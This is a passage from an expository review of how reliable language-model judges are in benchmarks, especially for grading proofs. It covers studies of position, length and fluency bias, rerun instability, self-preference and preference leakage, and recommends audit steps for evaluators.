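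In a separate test, Mittal and Arike deleted steps and had the judges rate from 0 to 4 how complete the reasoning was. With 70% of the middle steps gone, the average ratings were still between 2.9 and 3.3. The standard was a set of ratings from GPT-4.1, which could see the original solution and the deleted steps and gave an average of 2.2. This is weaker evidence than the results on false steps, because no person checked the standard and some steps can be removed without losing anything essential. It still fits the other results on resemblance. The judge in the proof course had the instructor's solution and objected to skipped steps, while these judges had no full version to compare against and mostly missed them.

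Mittal and Arike call the properties they test *faithfulness*, but neither test looks at how the model reached its answer.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Exact agreement counts a verdict as correct even if the judge's reason is wrong. In the whole-solution task above, GPT-4.1 correctly reported a fault 89.3% of the time but named the right step only 57.6% of the time. So in about a third of its correct verdicts, it named the wrong step.

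Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how closely judges' reasons match those of human graders when choosing between two responses. They split the graders' written reasons into short, separate points, about four per comparison, and asked each of 19 models to choose the better response and list its top five reasons. Another model then scored how well the judge's reasons matched the human ones, matching each reason at most once. A judge's *rationale consistency* is the average share of human reasons it matches.

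One task was to write advertisements of at most 100 characters for an app called Tips, on the theme of playing a game in advance to relieve stress. The human graders preferred response B. They noted that response A never named the app, used hashtags and broke the length limit, and that B left out the idea of playing in advance. Both o3 and o3-mini also chose B. o3 found three of the graders' four points, but o3-mini found none. It instead praised B for its emojis, its labels and a heading that read "Under 100 Characters". Those reasons would have applied even if B had broken the limit.

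The two models chose the human-preferred response about equally often over the whole benchmark, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. Some of their unmatched reasons may still be valid, because a judge can notice a real flaw that the human graders left out. The study covers general tasks, not proofs, but its lesson still applies to proofs. A judge that relies on surface features may agree with experts on the proofs used to test it and fail on a new candidate whose proofs look different. Wang and colleagues found that rewarding a judge in training for matching both the human reasons and the verdict, rather than the verdict alone, raised its accuracy on JudgeBench by 7 points.

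In a proof benchmark, the judge can identify the first faulty step and explain the error, and the expert who grades the sample can record whether that objection is correct. An evaluator can then report the share of failed proofs for which the judge's objection was correct.

### When the human grades are wrong

All these comparisons treat the expert's grade as the truth, but when a judge and an expert disagree, the expert is sometimes wrong. Experts also disagree with one another, as the USAMO study showed. Even for pass-or-fail grading of competition proofs, Ospanov and colleagues cite about 90.4% agreement between human graders, only a few percentage points above the best judges in Grayzel's test.

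As candidates get better, faulty questions and answer keys account for a larger share of the answers marked wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right when it could search the literature and run code. After the final runs, an automated analysis of the answers showed that two questions had not specified a convention, so the researchers' answer key allows for every convention the candidates used. With 50 problems, a key that rejects one correct answer lowers a candidate's score by two percentage points. A judge that follows its reference closely, as GPT-5 did in the experiments with false answer keys, would mark that answer wrong and appear to agree perfectly with the experts. *How Good Are Frontier Models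 at Physics?* (2026) also reports that expert re-grading exposed broken evaluations in leading physics benchmarks.

Chandra and colleagues decided against using a judge. A formula can take many equivalent forms, and they considered a model that compares formulas an unnecessary source of error. Instead, they gave the candidates values for the physical quantities and asked for a number. For example, one question about how often hypothetical particles called axions turn into photons asks for the rate at two specific masses. A program can check such an answer, and a candidate is unlikely to guess it. This approach works for calculations but not for proofs, because it doesn't grade the reasoning.

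None of the proof-grading studies above used GPT-6 Astra as a judge. The newest judges they tested on whole proofs were Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A stronger judge should make fewer mistakes on the same proofs, but an evaluator can't measure how many fewer if the remaining disagreements are mostly human errors. It makes sense to have a second expert read every proof on which the judge and the first expert disagree, with the judge's objection but without knowing which verdict came from the judge. It's also worth rereading some proofs on which they agreed, since both can make the same mistake.

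### What a formal proof checker settles

In mathematics, a *proof assistant* such as Lean is an alternative to both judges and experts. It is a program that checks each step of a proof, written in a formal language, against fixed rules of logic. If it accepts the proof, the stated theorem follows from the axioms. It rejects a proof that has a gap, however fluent the writing.

The checker does not test whether the formal statement matches the problem. For example, if the problem is to find the largest C such that a + b ≥ C√(ab) for all positive a and b, a candidate could submit a valid formal proof that a + b ≥ 2√(ab). The checker would accept it, although it does not show that no larger constant works. Somebody has to compare the formal statement with the original problem. The evaluator can do this once per problem by writing the formal statement and requiring every candidate to prove exactly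 that statement.

Translating a candidate's proof from ordinary language into Lean causes another difficulty. Solution C, which showed that n³ − n is divisible by 6, supported its claim about divisibility by 3 with only four examples. A model translating it will need a real argument at that point and may well supply one. The checker then accepts the repaired proof, and the candidate gets credit for an argument it never made. If the translation fails, the error may be in the translation rather than the original proof. To grade the original text, a judge would still have to compare it with the formal version.

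A checker also gives no partial credit and can't assess arguments that have no formal version, such as a legal analysis or the choice of a physical model. Grayzel expects people and judges to keep grading most proofs in natural language until formal checking covers the breadth of research mathematics. As that coverage grows, a benchmark that tests only whether a candidate can prove a theorem should require a formal proof instead of using a judge.

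## Order, length and fluent reasoning as sources of error

A language model's verdict can depend on which of two solutions comes first, how long they are, how well the reasoning reads and how the evaluator worded the request, whereas a formal checker's verdict depends only on the proof. The model's verdict sometimes changes even when the input is the same. Most of these effects are easy to measure, because the evaluator can compare the judge's verdicts with each other and doesn't need an expert.

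### Order

Suppose a judge compares a complete solution with an incomplete one, once in each order, and picks the first solution both times. Its two verdicts are then no evidence about which solution is better.

Suppose a judge model compares 100 pairs of solutions in both orders and never declares a tie. On 80 pairs it prefers the same solution both times. On 15 it picks whichever comes first, and on 5 whichever comes second. The *position flip rate* is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes with the order, here 20%. *Position bias* is how far the first position's share of wins is from one half. The first position wins once in each of the 80 consistent pairs and twice in each of the 15, for 110 of 200 verdicts, or 0.55, so the bias is 0.05. If the 20 inconsistent pairs had split evenly, the bias would be zero, but the flip rate would still be 20%.

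Norman and colleagues report position biases on MT-Bench ranging from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The table shows some of the judges they tested. Self-agreement is a reliability coefficient for repeated runs on MT-Bench, where 1 means identical verdicts every time.

| Judge | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Self-agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
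| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.367 | 0.992 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.219 | 0.988 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 0.114 | 0.105 | 0.932 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 0.077 | 0.253 | 0.954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.977 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 0.181 | 0.156 | 0.888 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.958 |

In the study by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had both the highest self-agreement and the largest position bias, a combination they call the consistency–bias paradox. Rerunning the judge with the same order can't reveal such a stable preference for one position, but swapping the order can.

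MiniMax M2.7, by contrast, has a small bias, but its verdict changes on 18% of pairs when the order is swapped. Much of this is randomness. A rough calculation from its published self-consistency suggests that two runs in the *same* order would differ on about 11% of pairs, compared with about 1% for Qwen. An evaluator therefore also needs a rerun in the same order to tell how many of the changes the swap caused.

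The published biases should be treated with caution. Without ties, bias can't exceed half the flip rate, so the flip rate of 0.20 in the example above allows a bias of at most 0.10. Bias reaches this limit when all the inconsistent pairs favour the same position. Nine of the 17 judges with both figures exceed the limit. Qwen's bias of 0.192, for example, would require a flip rate of at least 0.384, but its reported rate is 0.189. The calculation may count a tie as a loss for the first position. Or the figures may be the gap between the two positions' shares of wins, which is twice the bias. In that case, Qwen picked its favoured position about 60% of the time, rather than the 69% that the stated definition implies. The flip rates don't have this problem and are safer for comparing judges.

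Order matters more when the judge finds the question hard. The average flip rate rose from 0.099 on MT-Bench to 0.173 on JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct. For Llama 3.3 70B, it more than tripled. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the two best judges on JudgeBench, were less sensitive to order there than on MT-Bench. A judge that can work out which answer is right presumably relies less on other cues, such as order.

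The usual remedy for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders and average the verdicts. If the two verdicts favour different solutions, the pair effectively becomes a tie, so neither solution gains from its position. This doubles the number of judge calls. Randomising the order needs no extra calls and also removes the advantage on average, but it leaves more noise in each verdict. Grading one solution at a time avoids the bias because there is no pair to order, which is one reason to prefer it for proofs.

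### Length

*Verbosity bias* is a preference for longer answers regardless of their quality. Norman and colleagues measured it as the correlation between the difference in length of two responses and the judge's verdict. The correlation was practically zero (below 0.011) for all 21 judges. Norman and colleagues note that studies from around 2023 found much larger effects, but they limit their conclusion to the one comparison prompt they used.

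A more recent study found the opposite relationship, with longer answers tending to get lower grades. In *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hauck, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026), a model answered German questions about the world of a role-playing game by looking up passages in the game's sourcebooks. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, graded 4,680 answers from 1 to 5, using a reference answer and the source passage. Answers that got a 5 averaged 63 words, while the averages at the low grades went up to 113. The rank correlation between length and grade was −0.39.

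The judge was instructed to give a 1 to any answer that appeared to contradict the reference. Hauck and colleagues argue that every extra detail in an answer gave the judge another chance to find something unsupported. One of them regraded 50 answers by hand and differed from the judge by two or more points on five. In four of those five, the judge had given a 1 and the human grade was a 3 or 4. The best-scoring version of the system, which had reasoning switched off, also wrote the shortest answers, so its score may partly reflect their length.

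Neither correlation shows whether judges prefer long or short answers, because a correlation reflects both the judge's preference for length and the quality of the answers. A candidate that can't find the right passage may well write more. Its long answers would then be worse, and a fair judge's grades would also correlate negatively with length. Hauck and colleagues call their correlation direct evidence of a length bias, which seems too strong. The four harsh grades are better evidence, but four answers can't show that length was the cause.

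The near-zero result has the same weakness. If the better answers in MT-Bench tend to be longer, a fair judge would show a positive correlation, and zero would mean that the judge penalises length. Opposite preferences can also cancel out, for instance if a judge favours longer essays but shorter calculations. The values are also surprisingly small, since even two unrelated quantities would typically have a correlation of around 0.02, positive or negative, across 2,391 pairs. Something in the calculation may be pulling the figures towards zero.

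The two judges also had very different tasks. One picked the better of two chat answers with no reference, and the other checked a single answer against a source under a strict rule. Changing the rule may reverse the effect of length, so evaluators shouldn't apply a length correction from one benchmark to another.

A better test changes a solution's length but not its content. For example, Solution A could be lengthened by restating the problem and multiplying out the square line by line. Both versions prove the same thing, so the judge should give them the same grade. If expert grades are available, the evaluator can also compare the judge's average error on short and long solutions. If the judge grades short proofs correctly but long ones a point too low, real quality doesn't explain the difference. A marking scheme that ties each point to a proved statement should reduce the problem, because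 extra text then earns no points and loses them only if it contains a relevant error.

### Fluent reasoning

Many candidate models produce long reasoning before a short answer. A judge that sees this reasoning can check it, but may also be persuaded by it. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) measured the effect in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* by having ten judges assess the same answers with and without the reasoning. Each judge had to reply "certain" if it was sure that the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, without writing out any reasoning of its own.

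Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset and got 23.2% right. As a judge, it accepted 57.8% of its own answers as correct when it saw only the answers, and 88.0% when it also saw the reasoning. The table gives the results for four judges, first without the reasoning and then with it. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates, which are shares of all 500 answers.

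| Judge | Agreement with the truth | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2% → 33.2% | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% → 74.0% | 89% → 83% | 30% → 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4% → 76.2% | 91% → 75% | 45% → 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% → 84.0% | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% |

Qwen3-8B accepted most of the wrong answers once it saw the reasoning behind them. One question was who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video is. The candidate's reasoning first placed the song on the wrong album, then continued coherently to a wrong name. Tu and colleagues suggest that weak judges follow this local consistency and miss the early mistake.

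The reasoning made Claude Sonnet 4.5 stricter, but it's less clear that it made Claude a better judge. Claude's agreement with the truth rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. Most of the answers were wrong, however, so a judge could gain agreement by rejecting more of them. Claude went from rejecting 9% of the right answers to rejecting 44%. With the same error rates on a set where half the answers are right, its agreement would fall from about 81% to 74%, while DeepSeek-V3.1's would still improve slightly.

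This strictness disappeared when a stronger model wrote the reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 46.4% of the questions correctly. When the judges could see its reasoning, Claude's agreement fell from 90.0% to 55.8% and GPT-4o's fell from 88.0% to 51.6%. The share of wrong answers Claude accepted rose from about 12% to 63%. Tu and colleagues think this happened because DeepSeek's wrong arguments were more plausible. This kind of error is especially harmful in a benchmark because it rewards candidates for arguing well even when their answers are wrong.

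The results on mathematics depend on how many answers were right. On easy school problems, where 94% of answers were right, Qwen3-8B's agreement rose from 75.2% to 94.6% when it saw the reasoning, because it accepted 99% of the answers. On harder problems, with 70 right and 70 wrong answers, it accepted 37 of the wrong ones without the reasoning and 59 with it. GPT-4o accepted one without the reasoning and six with it.

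To find out what the judges were responding to, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into the reasoning, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun in 365 days. They then made the sentences false, for example by changing 365 days to 100. The answers stayed the same, and 44.8% of them were right. The table gives the share that each judge passed.

| Reasoning shown | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
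|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.0% | 48.6% | 24.4% |
| True sentences at the start | 61.0% | 18.4% | 1.0% |
| True sentences at the end | 86.0% | 39.2% | 1.8% |
| Mostly false sentences at the start | 47.6% | 23.4% | 0.0% |

Irrelevant sentences lowered every pass rate here, and had a larger effect when placed at the start than at the end. Making them false usually lowered pass rates further, but not steadily. As more of the sentences were made false, GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 18.4% to 7.8% and then rose to 23.4%.

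Tu and colleagues describe the true sentences as a test of fluency, but each one is fluent and merely irrelevant to the question. The experiment therefore shows that judges mark down reasoning that wanders, but not that they reward polish. Because of irrelevant remarks about oceans and bones, DeepSeek-V3.1 passed only 1% of the answers when almost half were right.

These judges gave their verdicts immediately, and the newest is from 2025. A current judge that reasons before giving its verdict should do better, as GPT-4 did when Zheng and colleagues had it solve each problem before grading. The more general remedy is to ask the judge for one thing at a time. If the benchmark measures whether the final answer is right, the judge can compare the answer with a reference without seeing the reasoning. If it measures whether the argument is sound, the judge has to read the argument, and a marking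 scheme gives it specific points to check in addition to its overall impression.

### Repetition and wording

Judges also give different verdicts when they repeat the same comparison. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same two answers 50 times on each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict. About a third of the tasks got the same verdict all 50 times, but on 28% of tasks, more than a fifth of the verdicts differed from the majority.

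That split determines how many runs a stable majority needs. A single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time. Matching it 90% of the time took three runs and 95% took 11, but on the less stable half of the tasks 95% took more than 50. Arithmetically, a verdict that comes up in 90% of runs wins a majority of three runs 97% of the time, while one that comes up in 60% of runs needs about 65 runs to win 95% of the time. Running each item a few times and repeating only those on which the verdicts differ therefore makes more sense than running everything 11 times. On a nearly even item, a tie may be the most accurate result.

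These figures come from two small, older judges and from answers of deliberately similar quality. Yagubyan also randomised the order of the answers between runs, so some of the disagreement may be due to order. The paper reports that the first answer won the majority on 72% of tasks with GPT-4o-mini as judge, but "first" there seems to refer to the answer GPT-4o-mini wrote, so the figure can't separate a preference for the first position from a preference for the judge's own answers.

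The *temperature* setting controls the randomness of a model's output. Setting it to zero reduced the disagreement to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining disagreement is probably due to how providers process many requests together, although nobody has established the cause for these judges. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four newer judges ten times each at temperature zero. Depending on the judge and benchmark, two runs gave different verdicts on 0.13% to 9.7% of items. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, but its rate was nearly 3% in a smaller pilot with other settings, so a published rate can't replace rerunning the judge in one's own set-up.

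Total scores are much more stable than single verdicts. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts, in both orders and at temperature zero. Repeating the same test moved the total score by about one point out of 100 but changed the outcome on 21.2% of the prompts. Of 105 changes between two runs, 56 favoured one model and 49 the other, so they nearly cancelled. One point still matters in a tight ranking, and three identical runs placed the same model 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28.

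Yorke then changed the judge's instructions and subtracted the disagreement that reruns alone would cause. Telling the judge to put accuracy first changed 26.9% of the outcomes, 6.7 percentage points more than reruns alone, but left the total score almost the same. Asking for a verdict without any reasoning, which also dropped some other instructions, changed 41.6%, or 28.2 points more than reruns alone. With these instructions, the judge's verdicts changed between reruns on only 5.6% of prompts, a quarter of the original rate, but largely because it called many more ties. The most repeatable instructions were therefore the ones that distinguished least between the answers.

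A test of wording is hard to interpret without knowing how often verdicts change when the same prompt is repeated. In Yagubyan's study, an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, but with 20 runs per prompt, some near-even items would have changed anyway. *JudgeSense* (2026) compares 25 judges' agreement across different wordings of a request with their agreement across repeats of the same wording, and finds that rewording lowers agreement on all four tasks. Agreement fell most on the task with a graded scale, by 0.181, compared with 0.057 on the next most affected task. Proof grading also uses a scale, so its prompt is worth testing this way, ideally before the evaluator has seen which wording favours which candidate.

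Running a judge several times and taking the majority vote removes only its random errors. If the judge accepts a false proof in 45 of 50 runs, the vote will be wrong but look very reliable.

### An audit before using the judge

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source program from RAND that takes a benchmark and a judge and automatically generates tests of the judge's reliability. It changes the formatting, wording and length of responses, and alters some so that the correct verdict is reversed. None of the four judges tested was reliable on all four benchmarks, which covered safety, persuasion, misuse and the behaviour of AI agents. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that guidance Google published in October 2026 recommends repeated runs, chance-corrected agreement with human experts, and several judges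 that each assess one criterion. The last recommendation needs testing on the material being graded, since RAND's earlier comparison of grading methods found that splitting a grading guide into criteria often made the grades worse.

For each check, the evaluator should count how many verdicts change and in which direction. Suppose that a plain rerun changes 12 of 200 verdicts and a reworded prompt changes 30, of which 25 go from fail to pass and 5 from pass to fail. The new wording accounts for roughly 18 of the changes and raises the acceptance rate by 10 points. The 18 changes matter to someone who uses single verdicts, while the 10-point rise matters to someone who compares total scores. With 200 solutions, a change rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so samples much smaller than 200 will miss moderate effects.

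1. **Swap.** Run each pair in both orders and record the flip rate and the first position's share of wins, with ties counted separately. Skip this step if the judge grades one solution at a time.
2. **Rerun.** Repeat the unchanged set-up at least three times, as Norman and colleagues advise, or five, as Ayyagari does. Make sure that the provider isn't returning stored replies. The result is the baseline for every other step, including the swap. According to Google's guidance, large differences suggest that the marking guide is ambiguous.
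3. **Reword.** Try two or three equivalent versions of the instructions. Separately, paraphrase and reformat the solutions without changing their content. If the grades move by more than the baseline, make the marking scheme more specific before choosing a version.
4. **Change the length.** Write longer and shorter versions of some solutions that prove exactly the same things. Their grades should stay the same. Include a few in which the edit removes a necessary step, which should lower the grade.
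5. **Remove the reasoning.** On problems with known answers, have the judge assess the final answer with and without the candidate's reasoning, and compare the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately. If the reasoning makes it accept more wrong answers, check the answers in a separate call that leaves the reasoning out. Do this for each candidate, because a judge that resists one model's arguments may accept another's.

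## Self-preference and shared errors between judge and candidate

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own output over equally good output from another model. A judge can pass an audit that changes the order, length or wording of solutions and still show self-preference, because the audit doesn't change who wrote them. A strong model might pick its own answers 70% of the time because it is biased or because they are better, so that rate alone doesn't measure self-preference.

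Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate the two possibilities. Their judge compares its own answer with another model's, and something other than the judge, such as an answer key, settles which is better. Three quantities then describe the judge:

- Acc is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is better.
- LSP (legitimate self-preference) is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is better.
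- ILSP (illegitimate self-preference) is the same probability when its own answer is worse.

The bias is how often the judge votes for its own answer minus how often it should:

bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

The first term is the credit the judge gives its own answers when they are worse, and the second is the credit it withholds when they are better. Suppose Acc is 0.6, LSP is 0.9 and ILSP is 0.4. The unearned credit is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the withheld credit is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the bias is 0.10. The judge votes for its own answer 70% of the time when it should do so 60%.

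Even this 0.10 doesn't prove self-preference. A judge that picks by coin toss has no preference, but its LSP and ILSP are both 0.5, so its bias is 0.5 − Acc. That bias is +0.40 if its own answers are better 10% of the time and −0.40 if they are better 90% of the time.

### Replacing the judge's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues therefore add a control. They keep the question and the opposing answer but replace the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge votes for the replacement just as often, authorship can't explain its votes for its own answer.

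In a repeat of the experiments from four earlier studies, covering 16 models and 9 datasets, this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. With the control, the results of half the experiments were no longer statistically significant. Judges are often unsure about questions they got wrong themselves, and then vote for wrong answers regardless of which model wrote them.

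The table shows how likely some of the judges were to vote for the worse answer. The figures for other models' answers are calculated from the published differences.

| Judge and dataset | Its own worse answer | Another model's worse answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, chat requests | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
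| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |

The smallest judge chose almost at random, but the two largest kept a difference of about 20 points on MMLU, the multiple-choice test. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the difference on MMLU grew steadily with size, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.3, 12.9, 17.1 and 19.3 at 72 billion. The 89.6% is therefore a poor guide to how a strong judge behaves. It is a plain average over experiments, many of them with small judges, and all but one of the 16 models date from 2024 or earlier. In the 28 experiments where a significant difference remained, the control removed about 75% of the measured self-preference.

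Strong judges are also harder to test this way, because they give fewer wrong answers. The figure for Qwen2.5 72B on mathematics comes from only 20 questions. A judge's self-preference can also vary by subject, as it did for Llama 3.3 70B, so finding none on mathematics doesn't rule it out elsewhere. Asking judges to reason before voting, which an earlier study had recommended, gave mixed results and seemed to increase the self-preference of the Qwen models.

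The replacement might be a more blatant mistake than the judge's own, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only replacements with the same wrong answer as the judge's. The results were similar but noisier. The replacement can also come from a model closely related to the judge, which is a more important weakness for someone comparing model families. If the judge favors the whole family's way of writing, the control subtracts that preference too.

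### Other measures and what they say about capable judges

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 mostly newer models on 100 open-ended requests, such as one for an easy way to clean a showerhead. Such requests have no answer key, so the researchers looked for pairs of equally good answers. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote none of the answers, scored each answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other.

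Each model judged equal pairs of answers in both orders. Some pairs included its own answer, and others contained answers from two other models. The model's bias is the share of pairs containing its own answer in which it picks that answer both times, minus the share of other pairs in which it picks a given answer both times.

LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs, compared with 43.4% for a given answer by another model, a bias of +0.307. DeepSeek V3.2 also favoured its own answers (+0.226), while Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured those of other models (−0.229). Altogether, eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three had no clear bias. Models that wrote better answers, or were better at recognising an obviously superior one, were not reliably less biased.

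A model can have a self-preference bias near zero and still be a poor judge. Llama 3.2 3B had a bias of −0.001, but it picked the same answer in both orders less than 1% of the time. Its votes depended almost entirely on the order of the answers, so they could show little of any other preference.

The study's measure is fairly rough. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, about twice the gap allowed in an "equal" pair. The bias figures by type of request are also inconsistent with the overall figure for at least one model. Qwen3-235B-Thinking has a bias of 0.124 overall but at least 0.33 in each of the three types that make up 86% of the requests. The overall figures for the extreme models are too large to be explained by some noise, but small differences between models mean little.

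Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, use other judges as the yardstick. Their *DBG score* is the win rate that a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate that three other models, voting together, give the same answers. When Qwen2.5 72B judged its answers against those of Llama 3.1 70B, it had its own winning 52.3% of the time. Llama put Qwen's win rate at 50.0%, so Qwen seemed to favour itself. But the three other models put it at 54.5%, so Qwen's verdict on its own answers was, if anything, slightly too low. (The three models' joint vote matched human choices in 74 of 100 comparisons, so small DBG scores are uncertain.)

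By this measure, larger judges are less biased. The score was 41.7% for Qwen2.5 0.5B and 2.1% for Qwen2.5 14B. The coin-tossing judge explains much of the apparent conflict with the other two studies. If Qwen2.5 0.5B's answers really beat those of its much larger opponent 8% of the time, a coin toss would give it a DBG score of 42%. Roytburg and colleagues reused the answers from the DBG study, and after their control the smallest judge showed no self-preference, while the 14B and 32B models still favoured their own worse answers by 9 and 12 points. The DBG score also counts errors caused by a judge's incompetence. These errors become rarer as models improve, so the score can fall even when real self-preference does not.

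| Measure | What it compares | What else can look like self-preference |
|---|---|---|
| DBG score | The judge's votes and other judges' votes on the same answers | A judge too weak to tell the answers apart |
| Roytburg and colleagues | The judge's votes for its own and other models' worse answers | Worse answers that would persuade any judge |
| Yang and colleagues | The judge's votes for its own and other models' answers in equal pairs | Answers in a style that any judge would like |

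An evaluator can separate self-preference from the persuasiveness of the answers by having an unrelated judge vote on the same comparisons. Suppose the first judge votes for the worse answer 62% of the time when it wrote that answer and 43% of the time when another model did, a gap of 19 points. If the unrelated judge shows a gap of 15 points on the same two sets, the persuasiveness of the first judge's answers explains those 15 points, and only 4 are left for self-preference.

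The studies agree that an evaluator can't infer a judge's bias from its general ability. None tested the strongest judges of late 2026, and none tested judges on proofs. Yang and colleagues tested a remedy in which the judge picks the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that wins on most of these criteria is chosen. This reduced the bias of four strongly biased models by 31.5% on average. Most of the reduction came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, so the bias of the other three can't have fallen by much more than 20% on average.

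### Judges related to a candidate by family or training data

A judge can favour a candidate that learned from it. Developers often train a model on text that a stronger model wrote, and an evaluator may later choose the stronger model as the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) recreated this situation in *Preference Leakage*. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the trained copies against each other.

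The leakage score is the percentage difference between the win rate a teacher gives its own student and the average win rate the two teachers give that student. For example, if GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 62% and Gemini gives the same student 38%, the average is 50%. The score is 24%, because 62 is 24% higher than 50. The table gives the scores for GPT-4o's and Gemini's students, averaged over two chat benchmarks.

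| How the judge is related to the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| It is the same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series (GPT-4 Turbo judges GPT-4o's student) | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series (GPT-3.5 Turbo judges GPT-4o's student) | 2.8% |

A candidate trained indirectly on the judge's output gained almost as much from the judge's bias as one trained on it directly. However, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed practically no bias towards models trained on each other's output. The bias grew with the share of training data that came from the teacher model, and Li and colleagues found no share small enough to be safe.

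Much of the leakage seems to come from style. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, the score for the same pair of teachers fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style. The teachers did no better than chance at identifying their own students' answers, although a small classifier trained for the task told the three students apart 82.4% of the time. Asking a judge whether it recognises a text therefore does not show whether it has this bias.

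Mathematical questions showed the least leakage, which is encouraging for proof grading. The study used direct comparisons without a reference or marking scheme. A scheme that awards points for specific proved statements leaves less room for style to affect the grade. But evaluators usually can't rule out a relationship between judge and candidate, because few developers disclose which models wrote their training data.

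The final scores of a benchmark can't reveal such favouritism either. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven models respond to requests that put children at risk. Three of them, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also formed the panel of judges. Each judge scored a response from 1 (safe) to 5, and the response failed if the weighted average reached 1.7. The weights, chosen to match human labels as closely as possible, were 0.70 for Claude, 0.25 for GPT and 0.05 for Gemini.

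With these weights, the panel is close to a single judge. If the scores are whole numbers, a 2 from Claude fails a response regardless of the other scores. If Claude gives a 1, the response passes unless GPT gives at least a 4, or GPT gives a 3 and Gemini gives a 5.

Claude Fable 5 had the lowest failure rate, 2.3%, and GPT-5.4 had the highest, 58.0%. Claude models may be much safer, but a Claude judge that favoured Claude models would also shift the results in this direction. The gap is far too large for the biases above to explain all of it, but a smaller gap would be hard to interpret. The panel agreed with parents about as well as parents agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.55, compared with 0.52). The panel's kappa combines all the candidates, so it doesn't show whether the panel was more generous to some of them.

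### Shared errors

Even a judge with no self-preference can give its own model an unfair advantage. Suppose a judge catches 90% of the wrong answers to questions it can solve and 60% of the wrong answers to questions it can't. Its own model and a rival each get 30 of 100 questions wrong. All 30 of its own model's mistakes are on questions the judge can't solve, so the judge accepts 12 of them. If only 15 of the rival's mistakes are on those questions, the judge accepts 6 of them and 1.5 of the other 15, or 7.5 in total. Accepted mistakes therefore add 4.5 more points to its own model's score than to the rival's, although both models got the same number of questions right.

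The control with replaced answers would correctly show no self-preference here, because the judge treats a given wrong answer the same way whoever wrote it, but the ranking is still unfair. The 89.6% figure explains why judges favour their own worse answers, but they are still not fair judges of their own model.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that judges also favor other models that resemble them. They measured similarity with a version of Cohen's kappa in which chance agreement depends on the two models' accuracy.

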